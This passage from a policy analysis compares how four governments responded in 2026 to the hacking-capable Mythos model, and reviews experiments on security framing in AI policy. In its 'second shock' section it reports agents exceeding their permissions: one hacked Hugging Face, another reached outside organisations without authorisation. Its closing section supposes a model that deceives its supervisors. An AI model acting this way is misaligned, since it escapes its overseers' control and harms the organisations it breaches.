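But he signed a version of it on 2 June, twelve days later. BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found only two notable differences. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

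Little about China or the American lead changed in those twelve days, so the race argument can't explain why Trump refused the first text and accepted the second. It probably helped to shorten the review, but whether he signed seems to have depended more on who had spoken to him last. Frazier and Rozenshtein call this government "by phone call". They warned on 26 May that the lack of a settled process would lead to overreach when officials panicked, and the order against Anthropic followed seventeen days later.

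### One shock, four governments

Mythos worried officials in all four places within about two months, so we can compare what they did. Each explanation predicts something different:

- If the frame crowds out safety measures, the United States should have done least to its developers, because it has the biggest lead to protect.
- If security language makes strict measures acceptable, the United States should have done most, and Japan, which justifies its model testing by national security, should have done more than Australia.
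- If the frame limits cooperation to trusted partners, governments should have gained access to Mythos in order of how much Washington trusts them.
- If the sceptic is right, each government should have used whatever powers it already had over whichever companies it could reach.

| Government | Measures towards AI developers | Measures for banks and other users | Access to Mythos | What the record fits best |
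|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary review, then a licence requirement for two Anthropic models and a request to OpenAI to limit a launch | Talks with bank chiefs, and a clearinghouse for software flaws | The government limited who else could have it | The view that security makes strict measures acceptable, and the sceptic |
| European Union | Nothing new. Powers under the 2024 AI Act took effect in August | An AI cybersecurity plan in July | By September, for its cybersecurity agency | The sceptic, and partly the trusted-partner view |
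| Japan | None | A working group of 36 organisations and short-term measures for financial institutions | Early June, after talks with the US Treasury | The trusted-partner view and the sceptic |
| Australia | None in response to Mythos | Warnings to banks, insurers and pension funds, and nine meetings with the industry | Early June | The trusted-partner view and the sceptic |

Japan and Australia are the most useful comparison. They use different security language, but neither has a frontier developer of its own, and they responded in much the same way.

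In Japan, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, brought banks and officials together on 24 April and proposed what she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving defenders early access to Mythos. The resulting group included the Bank of Japan and the local branches of Anthropic and OpenAI (Okasaka, *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*). According to Jiji Press's *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*, the group considered shutting down financial systems during an attack. In June, Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) published measures to prepare financial institutions for a surge in patches and newly found flaws. The measures give the work to banks and place no new duties on model developers.

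APRA, which regulates Australia's banks and insurers, wrote to the industry at the end of April and threatened "stronger supervisory action" against firms that manage AI risks badly (Claims Journal, 2026). But it did not propose any new requirements, Retail Banker International reported. APRA based its criticisms on a review from late 2025, before Mythos existed, so the shock made its existing concern more urgent.

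Japan's ruling party did use security language, calling models like Mythos "new threats to national cybersecurity", according to MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI* (2026). Katayama explained the working group by the danger that a cyberattack could spread to the markets, then added that Japan "must also prevail in the battle over AI", as the Financial Services Agency recorded. This looks like what the sceptic describes, because a worry about banks produced the measure, which would have been the same without the remark about the battle.

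The access column gives the trusted-partner view some support. Japan and Australia got Mythos in early June, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a later version, Mythos 5, only in September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But the EU may have waited for reasons other than how far Washington trusted it. Anthropic had earlier declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, and OpenAI was the first to offer the Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman who said that from August the Commission would use its powers under the AI Act to get Mythos if necessary. Access came about a month after those powers took effect, so the threat to use them may have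 helped. If it did, the AI Act, a product safety law, did more to get the EU access than its status as an ally.

The four responses were also not independent, because the June order against Anthropic affected the other three. APRA told Australian financial firms that frontier AI was now a third-party, concentration and sovereign access risk as well as a cyber risk. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reported that Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president, wanted access to American models and less reliance on them. In both Australia and the EU, the American order led officials to talk more about dependence, so here the measure came first and the economic security frame grew stronger afterwards.

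### The quarrel, the competitors and the banks

Events alone don't explain why the United States treated similar models differently. Tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos, but Kahn found that the government did not examine GPT-5.5's distribution in the same way. In June Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. McGuire spoke of "deep personal animosity" between the administration and Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk.

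The quarrel probably explains why the measure against Anthropic was so harsh. It doesn't explain why there were limits at all, because the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to hold back GPT-5.6, and the model did not launch on schedule. RANE, a risk analysis firm, treats the two cases as one shift in policy and warns that it could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

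Lobbying affected the measures in both directions. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks helped delay and shorten the voluntary review. In June, a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, preceded the controls on Anthropic, though the Commerce Department denies that the call decided the matter. Companies that wanted opposite things could all use the language of national security. The companies seem to have had most influence over timing and detail.

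The financial system's exposure explains why finance officials led the response, which the security frame doesn't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran much of the administration's work on Mythos, and the order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, which puzzled people who expected a cybersecurity agency to run it. In Japan, the finance ministry and financial regulators took the lead. In Australia, APRA and the Reserve Bank led among the authorities that watched the model. A model that finds flaws in operating systems and web browsers threatens banks everywhere, whatever their governments believe about China. Financial regulators also have ordinary legal powers over banks, so they didn't need to claim an emergency.

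But those powers don't apply to the companies that make the models. The United States was the only one of the four that could quickly restrict Anthropic, and it did so with an export control. Concern about banks could explain why officials wanted to act, but not why they acted against foreigners. The reason for that must be the economic security frame, or simply the law available to them.

### A second shock

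Alarming events alone do not explain the restrictions, since the summer's rogue agents did not lead to more of them than Mythos did. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. By September, people inside the companies were calling for a slowdown.

Trump responded by blaming "negative forces" for predictions that he said would not come true (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Soon afterwards he promised an "AI Force", refused to allow a slowdown and called fears that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax (CBS News, 2026, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). The administration set up the task force in October, but it imposed nothing like the June controls. A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for the leading developers also stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration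 Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

The EU went further this time. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, notes that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

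The American government responded more strictly to the first shock and the EU to the second. This is some of the better evidence that the frame matters. A model that can hack fits the American frame and American export law much better than a disobedient agent does, while the AI Act doesn't depend on an attacker. But the difference has other possible explanations. The EU's powers did not exist until August, so it could not have used them on Mythos in April. In Washington, the slowdown that people called for would have burdened the industry much more than a review of hacking ability did.

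### What experiments on framing have found

Researchers could avoid many of these problems with a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who hears a security argument. Those who hear it and those who don't are then alike on average in every other way, so a difference in their answers is probably due to the argument.

The closest study is part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One version of this second message included a quotation from Elon Musk, and another included an appeal to common humanity from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Respondents then rated two statements, one supporting more military AI and the other supporting cooperation with China, including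 common safety standards.

The message about staying ahead of China did little to change either rating. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking version carried the same warning of war but had no such effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or on chance. Every respondent, including those who read no article, first learned that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares different messages about a race and cannot show the effect of the race frame itself.

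In another experiment, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI policy, varying the content at random. Emails about economic competitiveness and emails about ethical harm engaged legislators equally well in both parties, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). This counts against the idea that competitiveness shuts out other concerns, at least in the states. But legislators who open an email about a policy may not vote for it, and competitiveness is a weaker claim than national security.

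Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary policies with randomly varied features. A policy that put safety before innovation was about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that did the reverse. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The study varied the policies but not the reasons people heard for them, so it measures what people want and can't show what a security frame does. Its results on warfare do offer a hint, since the preference for safety was just as strong there and the preference for international rules was stronger than for AI at work.

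Two other experiments are less directly relevant. bin Oslan (2025) gave 3,281 Americans stories about a possible conflict with China and measured their support for civil liberties, with mixed results. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which people imagined a Chinese AI breakthrough and decided whether to order a military strike. It tentatively suggests that such scenarios may raise people's estimates of cooperation.

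Ordinary polls give mixed results. A Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans found that support for building AI weapons rose from 39 to 53 per cent if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant losing the lead to China. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, compares eight wordings of a question about federal oversight. The wording about national security testing drew the least support, at 59 per cent, against 78 for the most popular. Because the wordings described different policies, we can't tell whether the word "security" reduced support.

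No published experiment appears to have compared people's support for the same limit on AI companies with and without a security justification. Even a clear result would do little to explain the June order, which took effect without voters having to accept it.

### What could isolate the effect

We cannot separate the explanations by comparing four governments' responses to one shock, because the possible causes vary together. The United States has the strongest race frame, but it also has most of the frontier developers, a broad export control law and a quarrel with one of the companies. Any of these could account for its stricter response. Japan has no company like Anthropic, so we cannot see whether it would act as Washington did, and adding more countries without frontier developers would not help.

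The frame is also hard to identify separately from the measures. The law requires officials who have decided to use an export control to write about foreign threats. If we take what they write as evidence of how they see AI, we count the control twice, once as a measure and once as evidence of the frame.

A case where the frame changed but the technology did not would be more informative. The American change of government in January 2025 came close, because the models stayed the same and the new administration immediately dropped Biden's reporting rule. But both administrations wanted to stay ahead of China, and Republicans had other objections to the rule, so the case shows the effect of party more than the effect of the frame.

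Researchers could also compare how one government responds to two dangers. Suppose CAISI finds in the same month that one model gives serious help to foreign hackers and another reliably deceives the staff who supervise it, and judges both equally dangerous. If officials restrict only the first, differences in the law or in company politics are less likely to explain the choice, particularly if the same company made both models. The cases of Mythos and the rogue agents allow a rough version of this comparison, but they came months apart and nobody had judged them equally dangerous.

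An experiment on legislators is also practical, since one team has already emailed thousands of their offices. Researchers could send legislators the same draft bill on model testing, with a letter about China for half of them and a letter about accidents for the rest, then count how many in each group sponsor it.

The most direct evidence about the American measures would be the government's own papers. The records that the White House is withholding from Protect Democracy include a draft order from May. Historians could use that draft, with the related notes and messages, to learn whether officials first feared a foreign military, a bank failure or a rival's complaint. They could also learn whether officials were already making the security argument when they chose the measure, or whether lawyers added it when they wrote the measure up.
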